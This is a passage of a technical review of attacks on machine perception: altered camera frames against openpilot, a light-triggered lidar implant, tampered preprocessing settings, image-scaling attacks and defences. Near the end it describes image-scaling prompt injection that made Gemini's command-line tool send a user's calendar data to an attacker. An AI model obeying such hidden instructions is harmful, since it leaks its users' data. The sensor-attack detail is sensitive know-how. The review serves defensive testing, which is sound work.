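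Pedestrians were at much greater risk than vehicles. Adding up the study's results gives accidents in 235 of 282 runs with pedestrians (83%) and 64 of 286 runs with vehicles (22%). Hiding a pedestrian typically took 14 consecutive frames, just under a second of video, compared with 48 frames for a vehicle. Jha and colleagues explain that the lidar recognised vehicles from farther away, so its readings could contradict the false camera data sooner.

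The study's evidence comes entirely from simulation, and the researchers carried out the attack's steps by *fault injection*, inserting errors into the running software. The study is therefore better evidence about the consequences of false object positions than about how reliably altered pixels would produce them.

In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a narrower system in more detail. They attacked adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Their target was the version in openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software from comma.ai that owners install on an add-on device. A malicious software update installed code that altered camera frames just before they reached the neural network.

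The implant began altering frames once the car was closing on the vehicle ahead and was only two or three seconds behind it. It changed only the pixels within that vehicle's outline to make the network overestimate the distance, so the car sped up. Openpilot processes a new frame every 50 milliseconds, which leaves too little time to compute a good perturbation from scratch. The implant therefore kept its pattern from one frame to the next and adjusted it as the vehicle's image moved and grew.

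In simulation, with no emergency braking and no driver reaction, this attack caused a collision in all 1,000 runs. The same kind of perturbation at random times succeeded in 3.5% of runs, and random pixel changes at well-chosen times succeeded in 0.7%. An established method of computing perturbations succeeded in only 53.4%, mainly because it had time for only a few steps per frame.

Zhou and colleagues then added openpilot's own acceleration limits and a simulated driver who reacted 2.5 seconds after noticing a problem, which lowered the attack's success rate to 82.6%. Adding automatic emergency braking with its own unaltered camera lowered it to 48.7%, but braking that relied on the altered camera made no difference. Two safety functions that share a camera can fail together, just as the delivery robot's camera and lidar could when data from both passed through one kernel.

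The 82.6% figure also depends on how large a change the driver notices. By default, the simulated driver responded to the altered picture on the car's display only if the average pixel change exceeded 15%. At a threshold of 1%, the attack succeeded in 20.4% of runs, and at 0.5% it never succeeded. The researchers also showed videos to 30 participants seated in a parked car. None said they would take control after watching the two faintest versions of the perturbation, though some did when shown enlarged still images. Using a parked car favoured the attacker, since a driver on the road can also see the real gap closing through the windscreen.

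### What happened on real devices

Zhou and colleagues also tested the attack on a 2020 Lexus NX running openpilot. With the car parked 10 to 50 metres behind another vehicle, the altered frames changed the estimated distance by an average of 16.2 metres. On the road, they ran two copies of the network, one on clean frames and one on altered frames, and only recorded the results. The copy given altered frames overestimated the distance by an average of 15.3 metres.

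For a full test, they built a mock car from plastic pipe, fixed a picture of a car's rear to it and moved it with two remote-controlled robots. The Lexus approached from 50 metres away with its cruise speed set to 28 miles per hour. Without the attack, it recognised the mock car and followed at a safe distance. With the attack, it hit the mock car even though emergency braking was active. The warning came 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before impact, less than the 2.5 seconds they allow for an average driver to react.

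This is the best evidence in any of these studies that altered frames can cause a real car to crash, but the paper does not give a success rate for the full test. Plastic pipe also probably reflects radar less strongly than a metal car would, which may have weakened the emergency braking. In simulation, however, combining the camera with radar also failed to prevent collisions, because the software averaged the false and true distances instead of rejecting the false one. The researchers used openpilot 0.8.9, from 2021, so the result may not hold for later versions.

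Wu and colleagues also built a hardware version, placing a small Linux computer on the cable between the camera and the host. It altered the frames and appeared to the host as an ordinary USB camera. This showed that a device on the cable can add a full-colour perturbation without changing the host's software. They also cite a 2022 study in which Liu and others added single-colour strips to images on a MIPI camera link.

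In August 2024, researchers from the AI security company HiddenLayer presented an attack on Wyze home cameras, which run a person detector on the device itself. In *AI'll Be Watching You*, Tracey, Schulz and colleagues (2024) say the aim was to investigate how attacks on AI might reach the physical world. According to SC Media (2024), a security news outlet, the researchers altered the camera's firmware using a known exploit and a flaw they discovered, CVE-2024-37066. The altered camera identified a human face as a box. In a separate test that changed only the scene, a large picture of a dog held under a person's chin prevented an alert.

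The Wyze work shows that altered firmware can defeat a person detector in a commercial product. It is weaker evidence about altered frames, because SC Media's account does not make clear whether the firmware changed the image, the model or the model's output. The account also gives no success rate. The researchers considered the attack too impractical to threaten owners.

### Simpler options for the same attacker

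Someone who controls a camera's firmware could suppress an alert or freeze the picture without computing an adversarial perturbation. An attacker who can run code on a car's main computer might even send false acceleration commands and leave the frames alone. On this view, few attackers with access to the input path would bother with the perturbations that researchers study.

Zhou and colleagues reply that cruder attacks are easier to notice, and they tested two. The first altered the cruise control's acceleration commands while staying within the software's safety limits. It succeeded in 81.9% of runs with emergency braking off, but in only 20.3% with it on. Altered frames succeeded in 82.6% of runs with emergency braking off, and in the same share with it on when the braking system used the same camera.

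Most of the advantage therefore comes from deceiving the braking system as well as the cruise control. False commands leave the camera's picture intact, so the braking system can detect the danger and respond. In a further test, the researchers replayed the exact commands that the altered frames had produced, while the braking system received the true picture. The success rate was only 34.5%, which supports this explanation.

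The second alternative was a seven-second recording of an earlier drive. In the first trial, 72.6% of runs ended with the car drifting into the next lane without a collision, because the recorded lane markings did not line up with the real ones. When the researchers chose a starting moment at which the recorded and live pictures almost matched, 95.1% of runs ended in a collision. A simulated driver who intervened 2.5 seconds after the attack began prevented all of these collisions.

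That last result shows less than it appears to, because the researchers assumed that the driver would notice the switch at once, whereas the driver facing altered frames had to detect a problem first. The comparison does show that replaying video is difficult in a moving car, since the road, traffic and weather keep changing. With a fixed camera over a factory line or an empty corridor, an old recording could match the live scene closely for hours.

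An attacker with only an implant in the camera can change the frames but cannot send acceleration commands, which Jha and colleagues assume the car encrypts in any case. In practice, this attacker must choose between a perturbation and a cruder edit. A perturbation is more useful if people watch the video or software checks that the scene keeps changing, because everything in the picture still moves as it should. Otherwise, a frozen or edited picture is easier to make and more reliable.

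Replaying old frames or removing a pedestrian from the image is also less likely to stop working when the model changes, since any model would receive the same false scene. None of these five studies tested a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in words, and readers cannot tell from their results on older classifiers and detectors how well the same perturbations would work on current ones. An assessor who doesn't know how to compute perturbations can still measure the harm from a replayed frame or a missing pedestrian by feeding old and edited recordings to the complete system and noting what it does.

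## Judging the harm from malware inside a lidar sensor

To hide a cyclist, malware in a lidar only has to change some of the distances in the sensor's output, whereas malware in a camera has to replace the cyclist with a plausible stretch of road. In June 2026 Hallyburton and Pajic tested the limits of such lidar changes, first on a real sensor and then on an autonomous vehicle running its normal software.

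### How a lidar builds a point cloud

A rotating lidar fires laser pulses in a fixed set of directions, and the one in this experiment completed about ten turns a second. For each direction the sensor records the *range*, the distance to the surface that returned the echo, or leaves the entry empty if no echo came back. Range r, elevation angle e and horizontal angle a together give a point in space:

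x = r cos e cos a, y = r cos e sin a, z = r sin e

Suppose a lidar 1.8 metres above a flat road measures a range of 20 metres in a direction 3° below the horizontal and 10° to the left. The measured point lies 19.7 metres ahead, 3.5 metres to the left and 1.05 metres below the sensor. That is 0.75 metres above the road, about level with a car door.

If malware changes the range to 34.4 metres, the point moves onto the road behind the car. Moving all the car's points back onto the road makes the car disappear from the data. A range of 40 metres would put the point 29 centimetres under the road, where no real echo could come from. Changing a range is simple, but making the change convincing requires some knowledge of the surroundings.

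### Where the implant sat and how light activated it

The sensor was an Ouster OS1-128 lidar running firmware modified for the study. The implant sat between the signal processing that turns echoes into ranges and the step that sends out the point cloud. There it could read and rewrite finished measurements without controlling the lasers, and the altered data still left the sensor on time and in the normal format.

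The implant stayed inactive until someone with a handheld emitter sent a brief coded light signal into the surroundings. The sensor picked up this light along with its own echoes, and the implant compared the combined signal with stored patterns. The matching pattern determined whether the implant forced the sensor into a fault state, added person-like shapes, or deleted real points. The light was no longer needed once the effect began.

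Attackers can also add and remove lidar points from outside the sensor, without an implant. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on lidar perception, calls roadside spoofing practical and cites earlier work in which spoofing added thousands of points per frame. *You Can't See Me* (2022) removed points from outside, using equipment small enough to mount on a tracking system that helped aim it.

Newer sensors make such spoofing harder. According to *MirrorDrift* (2026), some recent lidars hide the timing of their pulses or give each pulse a recognisable fingerprint, so the sensor can reject light from elsewhere. These protections might conceivably block a trigger signal too, but they cannot stop an implant from altering the ranges after the sensor has measured them. An implant therefore helps an attacker most on the sensors that best resist spoofing.

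The experiment is good evidence of what an implant can do once installed. It gives little idea of how much work it would take an outsider to write an implant for closed firmware and get it signed, because Ouster's engineers helped install this one in a closed test.

### How reliably the trigger worked

Outdoors, with the sensor stationary, the trigger worked from about 200 and 300 feet (61 and 91 metres). Indoors, it worked from about 150 feet, both directly and by reflection off a wall or ceiling, and between floors through a stairwell. For the moving tests, the researchers mounted the sensor on the roof of a passenger car and drove it past a person standing at the roadside with the emitter. The trigger worked at speeds of up to about 35 miles per hour (56 km/h).

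The longest distance and the highest speed come from different tests. The paper lists no distances for the drive-by runs, so its results do not show that someone could activate the implant in a passing car from 300 feet away.

The listed trials are also a selection, chosen to show a variety of conditions. Hallyburton and Pajic write that every trial in the larger set "ultimately" activated the implant, which could mean that some took several attempts, and they give no success rate per attempt. An attacker with only one attempt as a vehicle passes would need to know that rate. The trigger failed through the window of a commercial building.

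In the outdoor drive-by tests, sunlight occasionally set off the implant with no signal from the emitter. This weakens the paper's claim that the implant activates only when an attacker is present, so testing before deployment would miss it. A buyer who ran the sensor outdoors for long enough might notice an unexplained fault, or see the sensor report a person who was not there. Accidental activation also adds to the danger for people near the vehicle, because an implant could hide an obstacle even when nobody was attacking. The researchers expect a stricter trigger to reduce accidental activations, but they did not test one.

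### Whether software accepted the false person

Added points do no harm if the software that processes the scan ignores them. To test whether it would, the researchers took FCAF3D, an object detector for point clouds, and trained it further on 5,903 indoor scans of people. They then ran it on recordings in which the implant had added a walking, person-like shape.

In one recording, the detector reported the shape as a person in every frame where the shape was walking. In a longer recording from a different place, the detector did so in 6,148 of 8,006 frames (77%). At ten frames a second, that recording lasts about 13 minutes.

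The detector gave the false person an average confidence score of 0.35 in the first recording and 0.37 in the second. Its median score for real people in the same recordings was 0.21. The false person therefore scored at least as high as real people typically did, although an average and a median are not strictly comparable.

The 77% result is narrower than it may appear. The detector could report only a person or nothing, so it never had to choose between a person and, say, a post. The researchers also did not measure what share of the real people in these recordings it found, so 77% can't be compared with its performance on genuine pedestrians. They fairly describe the test as a check that the false shape survives one stage of processing.

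They also checked the spacing of the false points, since a crude forgery might be too dense or too sparse for its distance. Neighbouring points were 1.3 centimetres apart on the false person, at a range of 2.0 metres, and 2.3 centimetres apart on real people at 3.7 metres. Spacing should grow in proportion to distance, and in both cases it was a little over 0.6 centimetres per metre of range. A filter that checked only point density would have had little basis for flagging the false person in that scene.

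From this, Hallyburton and Pajic argue that an attacker could also match other properties, such as how strongly each point reflects light and how it moves between frames. They may be right, since the implant writes these values itself. Their experiment shows that one simple clue was missing, but they ran no anomaly detector or other defence against the attack, so the results don't show how many attacks a good detector would catch.

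### Three tests on an autonomous vehicle

The last tests used an in-service vehicle that the paper calls a tactical autonomous vehicle. It follows a route of GPS waypoints and uses a lidar and cameras to find its way and avoid obstacles. The researchers did not modify its driving software, and they sent the trigger from about 100 feet (30 metres) away.

When the implant forced the lidar into a fault, the point cloud stopped and the vehicle made an emergency stop on a clear path. The vehicle's health report showed only that the lidar had stopped sending data, so an operator would probably have suspected a broken sensor. Stopping is the right response to a lost sensor, but an attacker who can trigger the fault at will can strand a vehicle.

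In the test of added points, the implant inserted person-like shapes into the lidar data across the vehicle's path, along with the empty "shadow" that a solid object leaves behind it. The vehicle swerved to avoid the shapes, but they kept returning, and it eventually aborted its mission.

In the third test, the vehicle drove into a traffic barrel on its route. The implant had deleted the points in the forward direction, including those from the barrel, and the lidar went on sending correctly formatted data that appeared to show open space. This is the most serious of the three outcomes because the vehicle had no fault to respond to. Software that halts when lidar data stops will keep driving if false data continues to arrive.

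The researchers demonstrated each effect on the vehicle only once, under supervision. A single run shows that the failure can happen, but it provides almost no evidence of how often it would. They kept the video of the vehicle tests private because of a confidentiality agreement with a partner, and they withheld the modified firmware to prevent misuse. Both decisions are understandable, but they make it hard for outsiders to check the results that matter most.

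### Why the cameras did not prevent the collision

The vehicle's cameras worked normally throughout and had the same scene in view. They could not prevent the emergency stop, because the loss of lidar data was enough to halt the vehicle. The collision is harder to explain, because Hallyburton and Pajic did not examine how the software combined its sensors. They infer from its behaviour that it relied mainly on lidar to locate nearby obstacles.

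Earlier work makes this inference plausible. Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Partial-Information, Longitudinal Cyber Attacks on LiDAR in Autonomous Vehicles*, added random errors to the inputs of EagerMOT, a program that tracks objects using both cameras and lidar. Errors of around 100 pixels in the camera detections hardly affected the tracking, but errors of around half a metre in the lidar detections made it much worse. With lidar alone, the program came within 8.5% of its performance with both sensors. Two other tracking programs they reviewed also depend mainly on lidar detections.

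Designers favor lidar because it measures distance directly, while a camera measures direction well but distance poorly. According to the survey *SoK* (2025), which traces how attacks on sensors spread through a self-driving system, missing lidar points lead to a collision if lidar dominates the combined result, the attack continues without much interruption and the hidden object is close.

The camera's weakness in judging distance also lets some false lidar data agree with an uncompromised camera. A box around a car in an image corresponds to a *frustum*, a pyramid-shaped region that starts at the camera and widens with distance. If malware changes the car's range from 30 metres to 20, the car's lidar points stay on almost the same lines of sight and fall inside the same box. The car becomes a third smaller in the lidar data, but the image has no direct measurement of distance to contradict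 the new position. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), an earlier study from the same group, placed false points in the frustums of real objects and found all eight algorithms it tested vulnerable, including some that used cameras.

This geometry does not explain what happened with the barrel, which should have stayed visible in the camera images even without matching lidar points. The software may have ignored camera detections that lidar did not support, or its camera detector may never have learned to recognise traffic barrels. The published observations fit both explanations, which have different remedies. An assessor of a similar vehicle should find out which objects its cameras can detect without lidar, and whether a camera detection alone is enough to make the vehicle brake.

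### What malware can work out from lidar data alone

In the 2026 tests, a person with an emitter chose when to attack. The partial-information study by Hallyburton and colleagues, last revised in March 2025, considers malware that can use only the lidar's raw data. The malware has no access to the cameras and no information about the vehicle's route or the sensor's height.

The data format restricts what the malware can change. The malware can alter or blank out a range, or fill in an empty entry, but it cannot freely choose new directions for the points, because the sensor's construction fixes them. Blanking out too many entries can also trigger integrity checks in the software that receives the data.

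Malware can easily recover some missing facts, such as the sensor's height. The lowest beams usually hit the road, so the height is roughly the measured range multiplied by the sine of the beam's downward angle. A beam that points 15° down and measures 7 metres implies a height of 7 × sin 15° ≈ 1.8 metres. The researchers found that this estimate had a low average error on KITTI and nuScenes, two public collections of recorded drives. Malware can use it to place a false object on the road rather than in mid-air.

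Finding a real object to hide or move is harder. The researchers used a small neural network that, on this limited data, found only 57% of the objects and reported many false ones. However, the malware doesn't have to act immediately. By following candidates over several frames and acting only on a promising one, it picked a real object at least 90% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that the network might be too demanding for a sensor without parallel computing hardware. Hallyburton and Pajic later rejected a scene-recognising trigger for much the same reason.

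The team designed eight attacks and tested five. They left out two that need the lidar to report two echoes per pulse, a mode they describe as uncommon in autonomous vehicles, and one that would replace all moving objects with background. The table gives the share of scenes in which each attack made the software detect a danger that did not exist. The first figure in each pair is for 36 KITTI scenes and the second is for 135 nuScenes scenes.

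| Attack | What the malware must infer | Lidar only | Lidar and camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a false object | Sensor height | 97% / 100% | 56% / 36% |
| Replaying earlier scans | Nothing | 33% / 31% | 44% / 31% |
| Replaying scans in reverse order | Nothing | 36% / 32% | 44% / 23% |
| Removing an object | The object's position and the background behind it | 5% / 5% | 5% / 14% |
| Moving a real object nearer or farther | Sensor height, the object's position and the background | 65% / 67% | 60% / 57% |

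As the frustum argument predicts, a camera considerably reduced the effect of a plain false object but helped much less when the malware moved a real object along its line of sight. The researchers designed two stricter ways of comparing the sensors, which lowered most of these figures.

The percentages are the share of scenes in which the attack changes the number of objects that break a safe-distance rule in at least one frame. They are not crash rates, partly because nothing in a recorded drive can react to the false data. The paper also says that reverse replay caused dangerous incidents in nearly half of cases with ordinary camera and lidar fusion. That matches the 44% for KITTI but not the 23% for the larger nuScenes set.

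Removing an object scored low, but the test counted only cases in which a safe scene looked dangerous. Removal makes a dangerous scene look safe, so it could hardly have scored high, whatever its real effect.

The number of objects the software missed is a better guide to the harm. On KITTI, the removal attack made the lidar-only system miss an average of 0.49 more objects per frame. When the system also used a camera, the increase was only 0.06. Uncompromised cameras can therefore protect a vehicle against missing lidar points in some designs, though they did not prevent the collision with the barrel. Part of the benefit may come from the test system, which the researchers had not tuned and which reported many false objects even without an attack.

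To see whether a vehicle would act on the false data, Hallyburton and colleagues ran two of the attacks in the Carla driving simulator against Apollo 7.0, which was using both cameras and lidar. A false object made the simulated car brake hard on an empty road. Replaying scans in reverse made it crash into a stopped car, probably because an obstacle the car is approaching seems to move away when the scans play backwards. The attack code altered the data on the network between the simulated sensor and Apollo, so these runs did not test whether the code would fit inside a real lidar.

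The attacks that needed no knowledge of the scene could not be timed for a dangerous moment. In one recorded scene, reverse replay produced false and missing objects but no safety incident, because the relevant object changed lanes. Jha and colleagues' camera experiments suggest that being unable to time an attack is a serious handicap.

The light trigger in the 2026 study lets a person time the attack. Someone at the roadside can see that a vehicle is heading for an obstacle without seeing its data, so the implant doesn't need an object detector. Deleting everything straight ahead from the lidar data was enough to cause the collision with the barrel.

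## Testing preprocessing code for altered settings

The implants in the camera and lidar studies rewrote sensor data as it passed through them. Someone who can edit only a settings file can also give a model false input, because preprocessing code applies the same settings to every frame. A wrong value often raises no error, as with ResNet-50's normalising constants.

### Settings that can be wrong while every program runs

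Different models need different preprocessing. *ML-EXray* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, 2021) gives three image classifiers as examples. MobileNet takes colours in the order red, green, blue, with values from −1 to 1. VGG takes blue first and red last, and DenseNet takes values from 0 to 1. Preprocessing code written for one of these models will usually run with another, but it will supply the wrong numbers.

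Reversing the colour order changes a stop-sign pixel from red 200, green 30 and blue 40 to red 40, green 30 and blue 200, so the model receives a blue sign. Rotating the image by 90 degrees puts pedestrians on their sides but doesn't change the shape of a 224 by 224 tensor. Moving ResNet-50's crop from the centre of a 1920 by 1080 frame to the left edge removes the right half of the scene.

Resizing can distort shapes. If the code squeezes the whole 1920 by 1080 frame into a square, a circle becomes an ellipse 56% as wide as it is tall. In *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026), squeezing ultrasound images gave an average error of 49.45 mm, and every measurement was too small. Adding blank borders to preserve the proportions reduced the error to 16.59 mm with the same images and models.

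A wrong calibration value can cause errors in the software's output even when the image is unaltered. Suppose a program estimates a car's distance by multiplying its real height by the camera's focal length in pixels, then dividing by its height in the image. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 metres tall that spans 50 pixels in height is 30 metres away. If someone changes the recorded focal length to 1,200 pixels, the estimate becomes 36 metres.

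The value range is harder to picture. A model that expects values from −1 to 1 needs each brightness p, from 0 to 255, converted to 2p/255 − 1. For a brightness of 128, the two scales give:

Zero to one: 128 / 255 ≈ 0.502

Minus one to one: 2 × 128 / 255 − 1 ≈ 0.004

If the code supplies 0.502 to a model that expects the second scale, the model treats the pixel's brightness as about 191. Each brightness p in the image has the same effect as (p + 255) / 2 would in a correctly scaled image. Black becomes mid-grey, white stays white, and every difference in brightness halves. Qiu and colleagues compare the result to a washed-out photograph. The model still recognises many objects, so the mistake is easy to overlook.

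The opposite mistake doubles the contrast. Mid-grey becomes almost black, and anything darker becomes a negative number that a model trained on values from 0 to 1 has never received.

### Code inserted into Android apps

In *Beyond the Model* (2023), Sang, Huang and colleagues tested how many Android apps would allow tampering with these settings. Of the 1,046 apps they downloaded from Google Play, 517 used TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running models on phones. Of those, 320 used ML Kit, a Google library with ready-made functions such as face detection. They inserted code into 261 of the ML Kit apps (82%), or about half of all the TensorFlow Lite apps. The code changed the height, width or rotation that the app recorded for each image.

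The 82% is the share of apps that accepted the code, whether or not their models then failed. The researchers say that most of the altered apps they tested, chosen at random, no longer worked normally, but they don't give the number tested or any accuracy figures. They show results from two apps, in which face detection and the separation of a person from the background failed after a change of rotation. They measured speed only on Google's sample code, where larger heights and widths slowed detection. Some altered apps could not be installed.

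The attack also has a narrower reach than a compromised driver. The attacker adds code to an existing app and offers the altered copy in a third-party app store, so only people who install that copy are at risk. The attacker doesn't need to know the model's structure. The researchers could insert code at the same place in hundreds of apps because those apps shared one widely used library.

Drivers could conceivably produce the same fault. In code that Sang and colleagues examined, the app calculates the rotation partly from the camera orientation that the phone reports. Malicious camera software that reported the wrong orientation might therefore turn the image sideways without any change to the app. The researchers did not test this.

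### How much accuracy a wrong setting costs

Qiu and colleagues provide the accuracy figures missing from the Android study, though they studied accidental errors. They took preprocessing errors that engineers who ship models on phones had told them were common, introduced them one at a time into image-classification apps on Pixel phones, and measured how often the model's top prediction was correct.

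| Error | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Different resizing method | 1–3% |
| Wrong colour order | 7–19% |
| Wrong value range | Up to 20% |
| Image turned by 90 degrees | 21–39% |

The classifiers are from before 2021, and current models may tolerate some of these errors better. The size of the loss also depends on the task. For two object detectors, the wrong colour order or value range lowered the usual accuracy score by up to 4%, and a different resizing method changed it by only 0.1%.

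An accuracy test may miss altered settings that cause only small losses. Converting a model to run on a phone lowered accuracy by 1–2% even when the preprocessing was correct, so a tester could easily mistake the effect of an altered resizing method for an ordinary conversion loss.

Such a change is useful to an attacker because it looks like an accident. An investigator who finds the wrong constants in a file cannot tell from the constants alone whether someone made a mistake. However, a wrong value range makes the model worse at everything, so the attacker cannot use it to make the model miss one particular pedestrian. Changing the crop settings gives the attacker more control, because it can remove a chosen side of the scene.

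### Image-scaling attacks

The resizing method also determines how easily someone can hide one image inside another. In an *image-scaling attack*, the attacker changes a small share of the pixels in a large image so that it becomes a different image when preprocessing shrinks it. *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) traced the weakness to resizing methods that ignore most of the original pixels.

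They illustrate the problem with a row of nine pixels that shrinks to two. The method they show, bilinear resizing, averages pixels 3 and 4 to get the first new pixel and copies pixel 7 to get the second. Suppose all nine pixels have a brightness of 200, and an attacker changes only those three to 20:

Before: 200, 200, 200, 200, 200, 200, 200, 200, 200 → 200, 200

After: 200, 200, **20**, **20**, 200, 200, **20**, 200, 200 → 20, 20

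Six of the nine original pixels are still bright, but the model receives a dark row. The effect is stronger in two dimensions. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies one original pixel for each new one, so shrinking a 1920 by 1080 frame to 224 by 224 uses only 50,176 of its 2,073,600 pixels. Someone can therefore determine the model's entire input by controlling just those pixels, which make up 2.4% of the frame.

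The attacker needs to know the resizing method and the final size but nothing about the model's weights. For an implant that can rewrite whole frames, the technique is mainly useful when a guard watches the video or the system keeps full-size recordings, because the full-size frames would look normal while the model received something else. It could also suit an implant with a weak processor, which would have to write only about 150,000 colour values per frame instead of 6.2 million. *Adversarial RAW* (2022) extends the idea to the raw data that enters a camera's image signal processor.

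One defence is *area scaling*, which averages all the original pixels that each new pixel covers. In the altered row, each new pixel covers four and a half old ones, so the results are 120 and 160 instead of 20 and 20. The attacker no longer controls the output, but the attack still darkens it. The other main defence, a *selective median filter*, replaces each pixel that the resizing method will use with the median of nearby pixels that it won't use. This restores both values in the example to 200.

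Quiring and colleagues tested the defences on photographs from the ImageNet dataset. The median filter stopped every ordinary scaling attack and restored the classifier's original answer in at least 99.6% of cases. Attackers who knew about the filter began to succeed only when they changed about 40% of the pixels around each protected one, and changing 20% already left visible traces. Attackers who adapted their method to area scaling could still make the classifier output any class they wanted, but only by overwriting so much of the original image that the hidden image became visible.

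That last result is reassuring only if a person is checking the images, because the researchers counted an attack as a failure when people could see it. An unattended delivery robot would act on a visibly altered frame as readily as on a subtle one. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* found that most scaling defences were ineffective against attacks that also exploited weaknesses in the model.

The risk of hidden images also depends on the software library. In the versions that Quiring and colleagues examined, OpenCV and TensorFlow used a fixed number of original pixels for bilinear resizing, however much the image shrank. Pillow used more pixels as the reduction grew, and participants in a user study always noticed the hidden image. An attacker could therefore change the resizing method first and send altered images later. If the change lowers accuracy by only 1–3%, as in the phone tests,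 it might go unnoticed.

Recent work applies image-scaling attacks to vision-language models, which can follow written instructions in a picture. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes images containing text that appears only when the image is shrunk. The company used one to make Google's Gemini command-line tool send a user's calendar data to an attacker, with the tool set to approve actions automatically.

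How well such attacks work depends heavily on the final image size. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) shrank images from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64, and four commercial models then read the hidden instruction in 58.75% of cases on average. The rate was only 6.85% at 224 by 224 and 5.60% at 336 by 336, which suggests that a system should shrink images as little as possible. *Chameleon* (2025) reports a success rate of 84.5% across several scaling factors, but its method adjusts each image according to the target model's responses, so the two studies' rates should not be compared directly.

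### Comparing tensors with an independent reference

A tester can find altered settings more directly by checking the numbers that reach the model. The tester stores raw inputs, calculates the correct tensor for each on a separate computer, runs the same inputs through the device and compares the results. Ordinary photographs alone make poor test inputs because some errors barely change the tensors they produce.

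| Setting | Input that can miss an error | Input that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Colour order | A grey image, if the swap comes before normalising | Separate patches of red, green and blue |
| Rotation | Circles around the centre | An arrow away from the centre |
| Crop | A uniform image | Numbered marks along every edge |
| Resizing method | Large areas of one colour | Fine stripes and slanted edges |
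| Value range | An all-white image, which is 1 on both scales | Even steps from black to white |
| Calibration | A scene with no known distances | A target at a measured distance |

Trail of Bits used test patterns, including checkerboards and slanted edges, to work out which resizing method a system used. A defender can use the same patterns to confirm that the method has not changed.

The reference calculation has to be independent, or it may repeat the fault. If the tester's computer gets its resizing library from the same compromised update server as the device, both will produce the same wrong tensor. Ideally, someone who did not write the device's code prepares the reference from the model's original training settings. Those settings can be hard to find. *Tailored Transformation Invariance for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025) reviewed four papers published without code and found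 that only one mentioned the standard normalising step.

The tester should compare the data after each stage, such as decoding, resizing, cropping and normalising. The fault is in the first stage where the data differ, or in something that feeds data to that stage. ML-EXray automates this comparison and can also suggest a cause. For example, if a tensor doesn't match, the software swaps red and blue and compares again. If it then matches, the colour order was wrong. Logging took up to 3 milliseconds per frame on the phones tested.

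Checking only the final tensor can also miss changes to the full-size image. *Certified Interface Aliases* (2026) describes pairs of different images that become identical tensors after resizing. All 24 attempts to produce such pairs succeeded across four preprocessing systems that used whole-number reductions and fixed-point arithmetic. The model would give the same answer for both images in a pair, but a person reviewing the full-size recording could see something different.

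Comparing the model's answers is an even weaker way to locate a fault. The formal analysis in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (2026) implies that reversing the colours of an image has the same effect on the output as reversing the matching weights in the model's first layer. Comparing the input tensors distinguishes the two cases, because only reversing the image's colours changes the tensor.

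### How much difference to allow

Rounding can make correct code produce slightly different numbers on two devices, so tests of resizing and normalising need a tolerance. Stages such as cropping, quarter turns and changes of colour order only move pixels and involve no rounding, so the tester should require an exact match for them.

Rounding a red value up instead of down changes it by one brightness level, or 1 / (255 × 0.229) ≈ 0.017 in ResNet-50's input tensor. A test with a tolerance of 0.02 would accept that difference and reject an eight-level adversarial perturbation, which changes red values by about 0.14. It would also accept a one-level perturbation. In the linear model used earlier to estimate harm, a one-level perturbation would lower the confidence in a pedestrian from 99% to about 98%, while an eight-level perturbation would lower it to 47%.

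An error averaged over the whole tensor can miss small or local changes. Qiu and colleagues use the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared difference) divided by the range of the values. This figure stayed below 10% in every layer of one correctly working model. A tester who adopted 10% as the limit for the input tensor would miss an eight-level perturbation, which produces an error of only about 3%. The tester would also miss a 20 by 20 patch turned from black to white in a 224 by 224 image, which produces an error of about 9%. The tester should therefore limit the largest single difference as well as the average.

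Exceeding the limit proves that the data changed, but the effect on the model needs a separate test. In one ML-EXray experiment, converting film reviews to lower case drastically changed the numbers inside a text classifier but left its accuracy unchanged.

The whole comparison has to run again after every update, including updates to shared libraries and drivers. It should also run after maintenance visits, since technicians may be able to edit the settings.

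### When malicious code recognises the test

Malicious preprocessing code can pass every test that uses a fixed set of inputs. It can store a short fingerprint of each test input, process those inputs correctly and alter all others. Keeping the inputs secret helps only until the first test, when the code receives them.

Fresh inputs remove this opportunity. The tester can generate new patterns for each session, or take new photographs and randomly vary their brightness and position, then calculate the reference tensors. If the code alters 1% of ordinary frames, 300 unpredictable inputs have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95% chance of including at least one altered frame. This assumes that the code treats test inputs like any others. Random inputs are very unlikely to trigger alterations that depend on a particular date, place or light signal.

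Code can also detect that it is being tested, for instance because the frames come from a file while the camera is off. To avoid this, the tester can save randomly chosen raw frames and the tensors made from them during normal operation, and check them later on another computer. Saving one raw frame a minute takes about 3.7 GB a day.

A malicious kernel driver could defeat even this check by giving the recorder a clean tensor and the model a false one. A recorder attached to the camera's cable would capture the raw frames before the driver could alter them, though the tensor would still come from the suspect computer. The tester could then run the recorded frames through a separate copy of the whole system and compare the copy's detections with what the robot did. If the copy detects a cyclist but the robot drove on, the tester has evidence of a fault that the robot's logs might not show.

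## Dealing with replaced camera feeds in identity checks

Unlike a company testing its own robot, a bank that asks a new customer for a selfie doesn't control the device that records it. The customer can change the phone's software and may be the attacker. The bank receives a video over the internet and must decide whether a camera has just recorded it.

### A mask in front of the camera or a video behind it

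Remote identity checks usually make two decisions. Face verification compares the person in the video with a reference photograph, such as the one on a passport. *Liveness detection* judges whether the video shows a living person who is present. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) describes the two decisions as functions:

FV(x₁, x₂) and LD(V)

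Here x₁ and x₂ are images and V is a sequence of images. The system accepts the customer if FV detects a match and LD detects a live person. Like the classifiers described earlier, neither can determine where its images came from, so a sufficiently convincing video passes both.

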